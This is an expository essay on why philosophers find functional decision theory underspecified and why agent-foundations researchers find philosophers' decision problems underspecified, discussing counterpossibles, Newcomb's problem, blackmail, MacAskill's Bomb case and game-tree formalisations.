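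Savage's postulates are about preferences among acts, whereas the logical induction criterion involves only prices, with no acts or utilities. It treats a reasoner as though she had to trade with everyone at her stated prices, which no real reasoner has to do. Someone who doubts that hypothetical bets reveal anything about good reasoning will not be persuaded by a more lenient betting test.

The case for the criterion therefore rests largely on how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning about logic. They set out to satisfy only two: an algorithm can compute the probabilities, and no efficient strategy can exploit them. They prove that ten more follow. Savage could make a similar case for his postulates, but Garrabrant and colleagues also supply a procedure for arriving at the beliefs. A later theory, bounded inductive rationality,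 extends this kind of test from beliefs to choices.

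## Why philosophers find functional decision theory underspecified

A logical inductor can represent uncertainty about what an agent's program will output, but functional decision theory (FDT) also requires the agent to judge how the world would be if her decision function gave an output that it does not in fact give. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible, because its "if" clause is mathematically impossible. The equation for FDT includes this supposition but does not define it, and most formal complaints about the theory concern this gap.

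### FDT's equation

Yudkowsky and Soares start with a formula that evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept, which they adapt from Gibbard and Harper:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(a \hookrightarrow o;\, x)\,U(o).$$

Here a is an act, x is everything the agent has observed, and U(o) is the value she puts on the outcome o. The hooked arrow stands for whichever kind of "if" a theory uses. To evaluate an act, the agent changes her model of the world to show how things would be if she performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the changed model to notes on scratch paper, because it is only a tool for comparing options.

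An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) changes her model by conditioning on her act. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the node for her act in a causal graph. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) also uses a graph, but it needs a node for the output of her decision function, with arrows to everything that would differ if that output differed.

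Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. A working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, because both compute the same sum. If a scribe copies down the Paris calculator's answer, what she writes also depends on the sum, so causal dependence counts as a special case. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

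With P for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and V for the value of the outcome, the rule is

$$FDT(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(FDT(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big).$$

"Argmax" means "the a that makes the expression that follows largest". The underlining marks the name of a node in the agent's own model, so her program refers to itself, which it can do by quining.

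In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the function's output to the agent's act and another to the prediction, which determines the contents of the opaque box. Setting the output to "one box" makes it 99 per cent likely that the box is full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1 per cent likely. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so FDT recommends one box. A CDT agent instead sets the node for her act, from which no arrow leads to the prediction.

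The two theories also differ in how an agent responds to evidence. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on a new observation. An FDT agent instead intervenes on the node for her function's output given that observation, so she still takes into account scenarios in which she would have observed something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any sentence and returns the agent's beliefs about how things would be if it were true. It could give, for example, the agent's probability for the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false (both were unproved in 2017). Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know how to define this operator, so they made the graph an input.

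They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, which people handle fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is false, while an FDT agent may know her own program well enough to prove that it will not give the output she is supposing.

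### Supposing an act or supposing an output

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his main complaints. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares give two accounts of what the agent supposes. In the shared formula, the act comes before the hooked arrow, so the agent supposes that she performs the act, but in the final equation she supposes that her decision function outputs it.

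If FDT has the agent suppose that she performs the act, it is a version of CDT. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce all evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, and FDT would differ from them only about which counterfactuals are true. Schwarz thinks FDT would then often get these counterfactuals wrong. For example, say the agent can see that a box is empty, and the predictor has made mistakes before. In ordinary English, if she took only that box, she would get nothing. The claim that she would find a million in it is true only on a backtracking reading, and it is hard to read the sentence that way unless the predictor is very reliable.

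A case of blackmail shows that supposing an agent's decision function outputs an act differs from supposing that she performs it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens people only if he predicts that they will pay, and his predictions are 99 per cent accurate. An FDT agent evaluates refusal by imagining that her decision function outputs "refuse". In that scenario there is a 99 per cent chance that she never receives a threat, and so never refuses anything. Supposing that she refuses is different, because it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse.

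Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to say throughout that she supposes an output of her decision function. In the later paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares do describe FDT agents this way, as considering which output of their decision function, rather than which physical act, would lead to the best outcome.

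The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where he could not tell whether FDT was meant to evaluate acts, people, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments on the post that one can take FDT to evaluate the output of an algorithm given particular inputs. That clarifies what the agent is choosing between, but leaves open how to suppose that the output is different.

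Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The output of a given function is mathematically fixed, but a person could have computed a different function. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible even if she is actually the other kind. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups FDT with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the cohesive expected utility theory that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010. In both of those theories, an agent chooses acts by asking what successful agents are disposed to do.

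Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. She would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which is the impossible supposition again. A defender of dispositions could answer that a predictor who examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast, and nothing about that is impossible. But this answer doesn't cover a twin who reasons exactly as the agent does, if neither has ever influenced the other:

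| What the agent supposes to be different | Forecast of a predictor who examined her | Choice of a twin she never influenced | Is the supposition possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Same | Same | Yes |
| Her disposition | Different | Same | Yes |
| The output of her decision function | Different | Different | No |

An FDT agent cooperates with such a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and she needs the impossible supposition to justify it.

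### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

A mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. She accepts each step, including the contradiction, as something that would be the case if there were a largest prime. Schwarz points out that if FDT agents reason like this, their theory is useless, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. For example, if FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then it is a mathematical falsehood that it recommends taking two, and from that falsehood an agent could derive both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars.

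MacAskill tried to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so either mathematics and physics are radically different there, or every mathematical statement is true. He pictures a world without atoms or electrons, and therefore without anything of value. Imagining such a world does not help someone decide how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

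FDT's equation does not itself lead to this result, because an agent who intervenes on a node recalculates only the nodes downstream of it, not everything that follows logically. Her model treats the output of her function as a variable with several possible values and leaves out the calculation that would settle which one is correct. Still, the objection shows that she cannot draw the arrows by asking what follows logically from each output, since everything follows from the outputs her function does not give. She needs a narrower relation, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not define.

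Schwarz also worries that the agent's revised beliefs are no longer probabilities. When she supposes that her function outputs "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, yet she gives probability 0 to their consequence that the function outputs "one box".

Demski replies that logical inductors have many of the virtues of probability functions without being certain of everything their beliefs imply. This meets the objection that only a logically omniscient agent can have well-behaved degrees of belief, but it doesn't determine what an agent should believe under a counterpossible supposition. Demski concedes that researchers have so far used logical induction to define only a kind of evidential conditional, which gives FDT's answers in some problems but not in general. He calls the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals a grave difficulty that would seem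 damning if some other theory could avoid it.

The worry about probabilities also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. Joyce requires that the beliefs revised by supposing an act form a probability function and make that act certain. Schwarz thinks FDT breaks both conditions. In the blackmail case, supposing that the function outputs "refuse" makes the agent only 1 per cent likely to refuse.

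The second failure looks repairable. If the options being ranked are outputs instead of physical acts, supposing the output "refuse" makes that output certain. The first condition also holds within a model as small as the graph of Newcomb's problem, where the numbers form an ordinary probability distribution over a few variables. The condition fails once the agent's beliefs include enough arithmetic to work out what her function does. Logical induction cannot solve this problem, because Joyce's theorem requires full coherence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no separate proof for FDT.

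### What else would change

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem on Monday with a predictor who guesses, and on Tuesday with a reliable one. On Monday she has nothing to lose by taking both boxes. But if she supposes that her decision function outputs "two boxes" on Monday, should she also suppose that it does so on Tuesday? If so, two-boxing on Monday seems to cost her Tuesday's million, and FDT recommends taking one box on Monday even though the predictor is only guessing.

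Schwarz raises this problem in general terms. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened differently at a particular time. But a function's output for a given input has no time or place, and there is no good model of what to hold fixed when supposing that it is different. FDT's equation partly answers this, because the name of each node includes the agent's beliefs and observations. Her outputs on Monday and Tuesday are therefore separate nodes, and she intervenes only on Monday's. Whoever draws the graph still has to decide whether an arrow runs from one to the other.

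The same question arises about other people. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Demski says that nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject agrees that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asks what "sufficiently resemble" means. For example, how many votes beyond your own does a presidential candidate gain when you decide to vote for her?

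Demski's evidential answer is to ask how strongly your decision correlates with other people's, after setting aside some of what you know. A reader of the exchange suggested a simple case in which ten voters choose between two candidates. Either every voter has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first candidate or every voter has a 40 per cent chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If you vote for the first candidate, the chance that any other voter does the same is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. If you vote for the second, the chance that any other voter chooses the first is 48 per cent. So if you vote for the first candidate instead of the second, you should expect 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 more votes for the first from the other nine people.

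The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* that FDT cannot simply adopt this method. If an agent asks what she would expect on learning her function's output, she is following an updateless form of EDT. In the smoking case, learning that her function outputs "smoke" would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she would abstain, which is the advice FDT was meant to avoid.

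In the smoking lesion problem, an agent following FDT might count only correlations with other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. But suppose the lesion is harmless, and a program scans people for it, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. The program is an algorithm whose output correlates with hers, so she would still abstain from smoking. FDT therefore needs a measure of dependence between algorithms that is not just correlation, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is one.

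FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem varies with whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill notes that most ways of predicting a person's choice do not involve running her algorithm. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, or might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect her to take it. If such predictions do not depend on her decision function, FDT recommends taking both boxes, and MacAskill thinks it then loses much of its original appeal. If they do depend on it, FDT's defenders need to explain how. Until they explain this, he considers FDT a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory.

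Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases, but he also describes how a forecast based on nationality might depend on the agent's function. Suppose the agent is Scottish and takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10 per cent of Scots read as children. If her function had a different output, those people might choose differently too, and the statistics about Scots would change a little, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast. Demski treats such examples as requirements for a future account of logical counterfactuals. This is a sensible way for a researcher to proceed, but it also confirms MacAskill's point that nobody can yet work out what FDT recommends in such cases.

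MacAskill further objects that one could turn a lesion into a predictor by small steps, and at some step FDT's recommendation would suddenly change. Demski answers that every theory that recommends the act with the highest value has such jumps. A tiny change in a price can reverse a decision, and a tiny change in the probability of a causal connection can reverse CDT's recommendation. This answers the complaint about suddenness well, but in Demski's examples one can calculate where the jump occurs. To calculate it for FDT, one would need to know when a lesion becomes enough like a predictor.

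### When two processes compute the same function

Even if the predictor simulates the agent, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the simulation and the agent run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same thing. Whether the calculators compute the same thing therefore depends on how someone interprets their displays. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent should take one box under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two boxes under another.

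A generous definition of "same algorithm" has the opposite problem of matching too many processes. Philosophers who study computation in physical systems usually require some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and on most such accounts a single process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice.

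One of MacAskill's readers replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule translates the answers of one into the answers of the other. Similarly, an agent who outputs "two-box" can compare herself with a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes". She doesn't need to decide whether she and the simulation are the same algorithm, only which translation is relevant to her problem. This reply handles differences of notation, but it doesn't resolve the example of the economy, where a translation exists but ought to be irrelevant.

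A restatement of FDT from July 2026 tries to exclude such cases. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She departs from that act only if she finds a translation between her decision process and some other process, has good reason to trust the translation, and can gain by acting on it. She looks for translations by ordinary means, such as comparing two programs' code or testing them on many inputs. Nobody has found a usable translation between a person's reasoning and the US economy, so she can ignore that possibility. A programmer could begin to implement this procedure, but it still relies on human judgement to tell a shared computation from a mere correlation, which is the distinction critics wanted defined.

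Proof-based agents avoid the question because they need only prove what the world program returns for each act. If a predictor reports its forecasts with the opposite sign, a short proof can account for the reversal. But these agents start with a description of the world as a program, and MacAskill's doubt applies to that description, because someone has to decide which program a physical predictor is running.

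Demski accepts that a satisfactory theory should not make the economy depend on an agent's choice. He thinks he needs facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective, like prior probabilities. On that view, two agents with different graphs could both follow FDT correctly and choose differently. Philosophers already accept this about agents with different credences, so MacAskill's demand for an objective fact may be too strong. But they have less reason to accept it about graphs, because no laws constrain an agent's graph in the way the laws of probability constrain her credences.

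### Comparison with causal decision theory

Demski's main answer to the charge that FDT is unfinished is that CDT is too, because it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He credits the point to Yudkowsky, who made it about timeless decision theory, his earlier version of FDT. Formally, FDT and CDT are on a par, since each gives exact recommendations once someone supplies the right kind of graph.

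It is much clearer how to obtain a causal graph than the graph that functional decision theory needs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. One can find out whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch at random, but nobody can change the output of a mathematical function to see what else changes.

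Demski is not sure the difference is so great. He imagines a robot playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The simulation's moves always match its own, so the robot may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two are running on causally unconnected computers. Standard methods of testing for causation could therefore lead an agent to something like FDT's graph. But Demski admits that the agent would reach it by accident, without a principle that explains why the graph is right.

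A stronger defence of FDT would be that CDT also needs impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function behaves the same. Schwarz replies that no causal decision theorist has to say this. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we naturally imagine her decision-making leading her to do so. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce evaluate ordinary options without supposing anything impossible, and Schwarz thinks this is probably true of Pearl too.

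Demski also argued for the same conclusion on the grounds that physics is mathematics, so every physical counterfactual is a mathematical one. A reader pointed out that the equations for a physical system describe how it would develop from any state, including states it never reaches. So one can ask what would happen if the state were different without supposing that any mathematics is false. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

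The defence still has some force for an agent who knows her own program and all its inputs, since it is then mathematically impossible for the program to output anything else. But a causal decision theorist can suppose that a small miracle or a hardware fault changes what the machine does, which is at least possible. That supposition does not work for FDT, because a fault in the agent's machine would not change the output of a predictor's copy.

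### A family of theories

Some of the missing details were left out on purpose. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes three questions: whether an agent should think of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether she should evaluate her options with conditional probabilities or with counterfactuals, and whether she should use everything she has learned or follow the policy that looked best beforehand. He regards the 2017 paper as a "not-fully-formal" argument about the first question.

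Rob Bensinger adds that MIRI intended "FDT" to cover any updateless theory on which the agent is an algorithm, whether the theory uses conditionals or counterfactuals. The paper presents a counterfactual version because the researchers thought it would be easier to explain. It also calls FDT a decision theory rather than a family of decision theories because they wrote it for philosophers.

Even within this small group, people disagreed about which theories belonged to the family. Demski thought FDT could be either updateless or not, so it would include timeless decision theory, but Bensinger thought the name excluded that theory. Demski also divided Garrabrant's first question into three options. An agent might evaluate the act of a single body, the shared act of all her copies, or a whole policy. With two answers to each of the other two questions, that makes twelve combinations.

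CDT is also a family of theories, but its members agree about Newcomb's problem. The versions of FDT that Demski has in mind disagree about one of the community's own standard examples, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100. An updateless agent pays, while an agent who follows timeless decision theory refuses.

Treating FDT as a family of theories answers the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares should have settled every detail in one paper, but it does not supply a fully specified version. A counterfactual version needs the missing graph. An evidential version would need probabilities conditional on false mathematical sentences, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no definition of those either.

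Demski offers two toy models as evidence that such a member could exist. Modal UDT defines an agent's possible acts by what she can prove, and its verdicts are exact. The other is a one-player game, written as a tree of chance events and choices, in which the modeller marks the points the player cannot tell apart. At the start of the game, an updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A perfect prediction can appear in the tree as another point at which she makes the same choice, so she never has to suppose anything impossible.

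These models are a good reply to the claim that FDT's central idea has no exact content, but a weaker reply to MacAskill's promissory-note objection, because whoever draws the tree has already decided which predictions depend on the agent's policy. Demski also concedes that counting modal UDT as a version of FDT is awkward, since modal UDT doesn't use a graph of functions.

Levinstein and Soares take a similar position in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They acknowledge that fully specifying FDT will require a substantial theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, but they hold that the classic problems can be treated without one. This is reasonable when a problem stipulates an exact copy or a faithful simulation, since everyone can then agree on the graph, but it doesn't cover the predictors MacAskill describes. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Levinstein does not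 accept FDT.

### Commitments and metaphysics

Two posts from July 2026 try to locate the real disagreement elsewhere. The first, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, asks the reader to make one general commitment now: to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A blackmailer who later examines her will find that she refuses to pay. Because this is an ordinary effect of a commitment she has already made, she can see the benefit without supposing anything impossible. But the author concedes in a footnote that she still needs the correct counterfactuals when deciding what to commit to in dealing with someone similar but not identical to her. This is Beckstead's question about voters again, which the author sets aside as part of the older dispute between CDT and EDT.

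*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, by the same author, argues that FDT lacks a claim about reality as well as a definition. Suppose an agent who has never thought about commitments is already facing a blackmailer. FDT advises her to refuse, but according to the post, this advice makes sense only if one adds such a claim. Perhaps other branches of reality exist, and her refusal prevents the threat there. Perhaps her refusal makes it the case that the threat never happened. Or perhaps she is the abstract computation itself, which determines whether anyone receives a threat at all.

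Yudkowsky and Soares declined to take a position on the metaphysical status of computations. They could answer that their hypotheticals are only aids to calculation, so the agent need not believe in them. According to the post, she still needs a reason to base her decision on them when she can see that the threat is real.

Dai commented that his first post on UDT stated such assumptions explicitly. In it, he described the agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and he took seriously the idea that all mathematical structures exist. He thinks this fits well with ignoring evidence about which possible world one is in, since the other worlds would be just as real. He is less sure what could support ignoring evidence about mathematical facts, because it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too.

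## Why agent-foundations researchers find philosophers' decision problems underspecified

Agent-foundations researchers complain that the problems philosophers use to test theories are vague. A typical problem describes an agent who has already seen certain things and must now choose. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski argues that anyone who states such a problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He would judge a theory by how well its followers do across all the situations the construction might produce, including those the stated problem leaves out.

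The smoking lesion problem is hard to construct. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone followed simple evidential decision theory (EDT), nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent can face the problem only if the people around her decide differently and she doesn't know it. They advise philosophers to abandon the case, although their abstract cites it as evidence that functional decision theory (FDT) outperforms EDT.

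Newcomb's problem has attracted the same complaint. According to *Decision Theory FAQ*, a decision rule is defined only relative to a formal version of a problem. A reader of the FAQ called Newcomb's problem "underspecified English", because a perfect forecast seems to conflict with a free choice afterwards unless one assumes something more, such as backward causation. The reader proposed a version in which the player submits a program that the predictor can test as often as he likes. This version is clearly constructed, but it changes the question because submitting a program affects the forecast, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends submitting a program that takes one box.

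### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. If the forecast was Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the forecast was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect.

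CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision function output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb.

Strictly, FDT's advice depends on how bad it is to burn to death. Let L be that loss in dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left burns with probability 10⁻²⁴, while one whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100. By the prior, meaning the probabilities before she has seen anything, Left is the better policy if

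$$10^{-24} \times L < \$100, \quad \text{or} \quad L < \$10^{26}.$$

If burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶, FDT recommends Right too. One of MacAskill's readers suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, since people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes. With the fine, Left is the better policy whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 9 per cent.

The blackmail case has the same structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a version in which the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11 per cent it would cost $1,100, so FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 per cent, a slip.)

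### What the simulation sees

MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, and the best policy depends on this. An agent who sees no bomb should take Left, since it is free. The table shows how she fares under each policy for the case where she does see one:

| What the simulation sees | Policy: Right on seeing a bomb | Policy: Left on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ cases | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases |
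| A bomb | Pays $100 in nearly every case | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, and the predictor leaves that box empty unless the predictor makes a mistake. A real agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and the real agent's reaction to the bomb had no influence on the forecast. Updateless decision theory (UDT) then recommends Right, as CDT does. UDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

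The note creates a further difficulty because whether the agent reads it depends on the forecast, which may depend on how she would respond to reading it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* calls the original case "a bit confusing and underspecified" and stipulates that the forecast is about what she would do on seeing a bomb. The complaint about MacAskill's case is therefore correct, but one sentence fixes the wording, and people still disagree about the repaired case.

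If a simulation sees exactly what the agent sees, she cannot tell whether she is the simulation. One commenter on MacAskill's post imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whether she is the simulated agent or the real one. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot represent her values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The case for Left thus depends on what she is assumed to want, as well as on how she came to be there.

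### Bomb as a game tree

Demski thinks that game theory already has the right format for stating decision problems, the one-player game tree that he uses as a toy model of FDT. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define such trees exactly. Every branch ends in a payoff, and chance has fixed probabilities at its forks. Forks that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and she must use the same strategy at all of them, though she may randomise. The expected utility of a strategy μ is

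$$U(\mu) = \sum_z P(z \mid \mu)\,u(z),$$

where z ranges over the endpoints and P(z | μ) is the product of the probabilities along the path to z. A strategy is ex-ante optimal if no other strategy has a higher U. As cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, had proposed, UDT amounts to choosing such a strategy.

Tewolde and colleagues treat a simulated agent and the real one as a single player with an imperfect memory, since the real agent has no access to what the simulation saw. The repaired version of Bomb becomes this tree:

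1. The simulated agent sees a bomb and chooses Left or Right.
2. Chance makes the forecast match that choice with probability 1 − ε, where ε is 10⁻²⁴.
3. If the forecast is Right, the real agent sees a bomb and chooses. If it is Left, she sees no bomb, takes Left and loses nothing.

The two forks where she sees a bomb belong to the same information set. If she takes Left there with probability s, her expected loss is

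$$\big[(1-s)(1-\varepsilon) + s\varepsilon\big] \times \big[sL + (1-s)\,100\big].$$

The first bracket is the probability that the real agent faces a bomb, and the second is her expected loss if she does. Her overall expected loss is εL if she always takes Left and 100(1 − ε) if she always takes Right, and no mixture has a lower expected loss than the better of these two. Left is therefore optimal if L is below about $10²⁶.

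If the tree instead starts after she has seen the bomb and knows that she is the real agent, only one fork remains. She loses L if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so she should take Right. The boxes and payoffs are the same in both trees, but the recommended act depends on where the tree begins.

People who accept the longer tree may still disagree about how to choose within it. Tewolde and colleagues study two alternatives to ex-ante optimality, both based on whether the player would want to depart from her strategy at some information set. In the version based on CDT, she assumes that departing at one fork leaves her choices at all other forks unchanged, including those in the same information set.

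Suppose L is $10 million and her strategy in Bomb is to take Right. She thinks she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Switching to Left would save about $100 if she is the simulation but cost nearly $10 million if she is real, so she keeps to Right. If her strategy is instead to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, and switching to Right would put a bomb in the box that the real agent is going to take. She therefore keeps to Left, so both strategies are stable. In the version based on EDT, she assumes that she would switch at both forks, and only Left is stable.

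### Bomb in Savage's framework

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2003), in *Trees and Decisions*, point out that a tree is not yet in the form decision theory requires, because decision theory treats acts as functions from states to consequences. Demski argues that there are only two ways to put Bomb into Savage's framework. One can leave out the predictor and keep only the choice between burning and paying $100, or one can include the predictor, in which case Savage's formula favors Left. The second option looks like this:

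| | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left on seeing a bomb | No bomb, no loss | Burns to death |
| Right on seeing a bomb | Pays $100 | No bomb, no loss |

With a probability of 10⁻²⁴ for the second column, Left has the higher expected utility unless L is enormous. But a causal decision theorist will object to these states, as she did to "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" in Newcomb's problem. If the states are "bomb" and "no bomb", the two policies have the same result when there is no bomb and Right is better when there is one, so Right is at least as good whatever the probabilities.

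If the agent could choose her policy before the predictor ran the simulation, a causal decision theorist would accept Demski's states and recommend Left. Savage's framework therefore does not settle the dispute, because its user has to decide what depends on the choice before filling in the table. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about a naive theory that takes its probabilities as given. Where CDT and EDT disagree, the user has to choose between them before the problem counts as well-defined.

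### Why philosophers start from present beliefs

Philosophers can answer that Bomb leaves out nothing relevant. On the standard view, as Mullen (2018) puts it, an agent ought to choose the best option in light of her beliefs and desires. The history of her situation matters only insofar as it affects what she now believes. In Bomb, she believes that the predictor was extremely reliable, that it predicted she would take Right, and that Left contains a bomb. Since she can see the bomb, the low prior probability of burning under a policy of taking Left gives her no reason to take it. Schwarz agrees that how a situation arose generally doesn't affect which choice is right, but he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

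Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. She does not need expected utility theory to see that losing $100 is better than burning to death. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it.

Demski replies that objecting to FDT because of Bomb is like objecting to a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. An agent who takes Left has accepted a tiny risk to save $100, and in this case she was unlucky. Another reader compares her to a passenger whose plane crashes, and says we should not call that passenger foolish for boarding. These analogies defend adopting the policy better than they defend carrying it out. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, but the agent in Bomb can still take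 Right. Likewise, if the passenger could still get off the plane, the low risk of a crash when she boarded would be no reason to stay.

Several of MacAskill's readers offer Parfit's hitchhiker as a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He judges this correctly 99 per cent of the time. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, agents who would pay lose $10,990 on average and agents who would not pay lose $990,000. Yet once the agent is in the city, she is certain that paying will only cost her money, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids her to pay, assuming she cares about nothing else. To many people this verdict seems much less obvious than the one in Bomb, which follows from the same principle.

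### Criteria for acts and procedures for agents

MacAskill explains the hitchhiker and similar cases by separating what makes an act right from the procedure an agent should follow. A utilitarian, for example, may judge acts by their effects on total wellbeing but do more good by following a rule against lying.

CDT and EDT are criteria for acts. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure an agent should run, so he finds it odd that they present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. He would apply CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but it may still be right to be a person who cooperates, because others can often tell what kind of person one is. Schwarz suggests that one could instead design a successful agent by building one that follows CDT but cares about other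 people. Such an agent would cooperate with her twin because she would not want the twin to go to prison.

Demski objects to evaluating acts, policies and procedures separately. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT fails this test because an agent following it can conclude that it should stop using CDT in future problems. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce in conversation, accept this result and consider such inconsistency over time rational. The distinction between criteria and procedures shows that this position is coherent, but not that a theory of rational choice should keep the two apart.

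### Which theory gets the most utility

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. But Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows that this depends on which people one compares. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. FDT recommends leaving it, and CDT and EDT recommend taking it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000, the average winnings are:

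| People compared | Leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full | Take both if both boxes are full |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the predictor tests | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Only those who see both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test CDT generally does better, as in the second row. Demski uses the first row because it includes everyone the construction produces. Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his test is better.

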